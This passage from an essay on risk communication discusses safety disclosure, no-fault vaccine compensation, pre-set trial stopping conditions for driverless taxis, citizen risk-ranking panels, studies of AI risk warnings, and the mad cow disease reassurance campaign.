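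Disclosure can also reduce the danger itself. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. In *Mutual Benefit* (2024), Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues propose that driverless car companies compensate the communities where they test by sharing some of their test data through a trusted body. Nobody has yet shown that this would change residents' opinion of the cars.

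### Paying the injured

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove most of its American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault scheme, which pays people injured by vaccines from a tax on each dose. Claimants don't have to show that anybody was careless. If their injury is on an official list and began within a set time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it.

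By 2025 people had filed about 28,000 claims, and the scheme had compensated about 12,000 of them and paid out more than $5 billion. In recent decades it has compensated about one person per million doses, and in most of those cases the government settled without conceding that the vaccine was to blame. Opponents of vaccination often cite the totals without the number of doses given, which makes them sound alarming.

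The scheme kept manufacturers in business, but the evidence that it reassured parents is much weaker. More than 5,000 families filed claims that vaccines had caused autism. The court rejected the test cases in 2009 and 2010, but the belief persisted. Compensation is still worth paying, because a few people bear the harm of a programme that protects everyone. COVID-19 vaccines came under a separate, much less generous scheme, which had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims by the middle of 2025, a record that could easily make people angrier.

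No-fault payment also weakens one incentive for companies to be careful, since a careless manufacturer pays the same tax per dose as a careful one. Ordinary liability keeps that incentive, and the public seems to value such liability. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents thought that holding biotechnology companies liable for any damage was a particularly important condition for trusting the regulation of modified crops, along with labelling and public consultation.

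### Stopping conditions

One of the most reassuring items on Slovic's list was a local board with the authority to close the plant. A published stopping condition is similar because the company agrees in advance what result will end or pause a trial.

A stricter condition for ending a trial stops more dangerous systems but also more safe ones. Suppose a city permits driverless taxis for a trial distance over which a safe fleet would cause an average of 0.5 serious injuries and a dangerous fleet would cause three. If the trial ends at the first serious injury, the city will stop the dangerous fleet 95% of the time, but also the safe one 39% of the time. If it ends at the second, those figures drop to 80% and 9%. If the city fixes the number beforehand, the company can't explain away a second injury, and officials have a reason not to panic at the first.

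Pausing the use of a product can frighten people, who may lose confidence in it even when the system that checks its safety is working well. In April 2021 American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine for ten days, after six women among nearly seven million recipients had developed a rare type of blood clot. In YouGov's polls the share of Americans who thought that vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%, while opinions of the other two vaccines hardly changed. Officials had not published a threshold for pausing in advance, so the case doesn't show whether doing so would have reduced the alarm.

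### Panels that rank risks

Surveys record what people think of a hazard before they have studied it. In 2001, Keith Florig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a more demanding method. Researchers first describe each risk on a standard sheet that covers the expected deaths and illnesses, the uncertainty, the potential for catastrophe and how far people can control their exposure. Participants use the sheets to rank the risks alone, then discuss them in a group and rank them again. They also say how much each of these factors matters to them, so researchers can check whether the rankings are consistent with those answers.

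In the first large test, 218 risk managers ranked the dangers facing pupils at an imaginary school. The two kinds of ranking agreed reasonably well, and participants were satisfied with the process. Different groups produced similar lists even when they disagreed about which qualities mattered most. Ordinary residents might find the task harder, since risk managers are used to such tables. Henry Willis and others have since adapted the method to ecological damage, terrorism and natural disasters.

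The method directly addresses the dispute between Sunstein and Slovic, because participants see the death figures before deciding whether to give extra weight to fairness or catastrophe. It doesn't calm people who didn't take part, because they haven't read the sheets. A government also has to use the result. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States, concludes that the consultations are unlikely to build trust because policymakers did not respond to what people told them.

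### Telling people about the risks of AI

Chatbots usually carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller information would help people who use chatbots for health questions. Of the 500 Americans in the study, 116 saw only the usual warning. The others first read cards describing specific risks, with examples of bad answers, and some also learned why chatbots produce them. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations.

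The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But people became no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The cards made them less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but did not change their preference for chatbots as companions. That is a little worrying, because the lawsuits against OpenAI concern that kind of use.

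Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted chatbots too much. Participants never had to tell good answers from bad ones, so the experiment can't show whether the cards improved their judgement. But it shows that honest information about AI can make people warier, so a company that only wanted to keep people calm would have kept the short warning.

Information can raise alarm about larger risks too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a Harvard book talk on existential risk from AI, whose median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Those who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. People who attend such a talk are not typical of the public, and the survey does not show whether they learned something or just found the speaker persuasive.

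### When calm is the wrong aim

Reassurance does harm when the danger is real and people can still do something about it. People who ignore radon in their homes, for example, need to be worried enough to buy a test. If people are angry because a company hid a defect, the company should repair the defect and disclose the records, whether or not the anger fades.

Britain's handling of mad cow disease shows how reassurance can do harm. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, which was not evidence that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people, and it has since killed nearly 180 in Britain. The official inquiry found in 2000 that ministers had believed what they said and feared an overreaction, but that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake".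 It also found that people had applied the rules meant to keep infected tissue out of food less rigorously because many did not believe the disease threatened human life.
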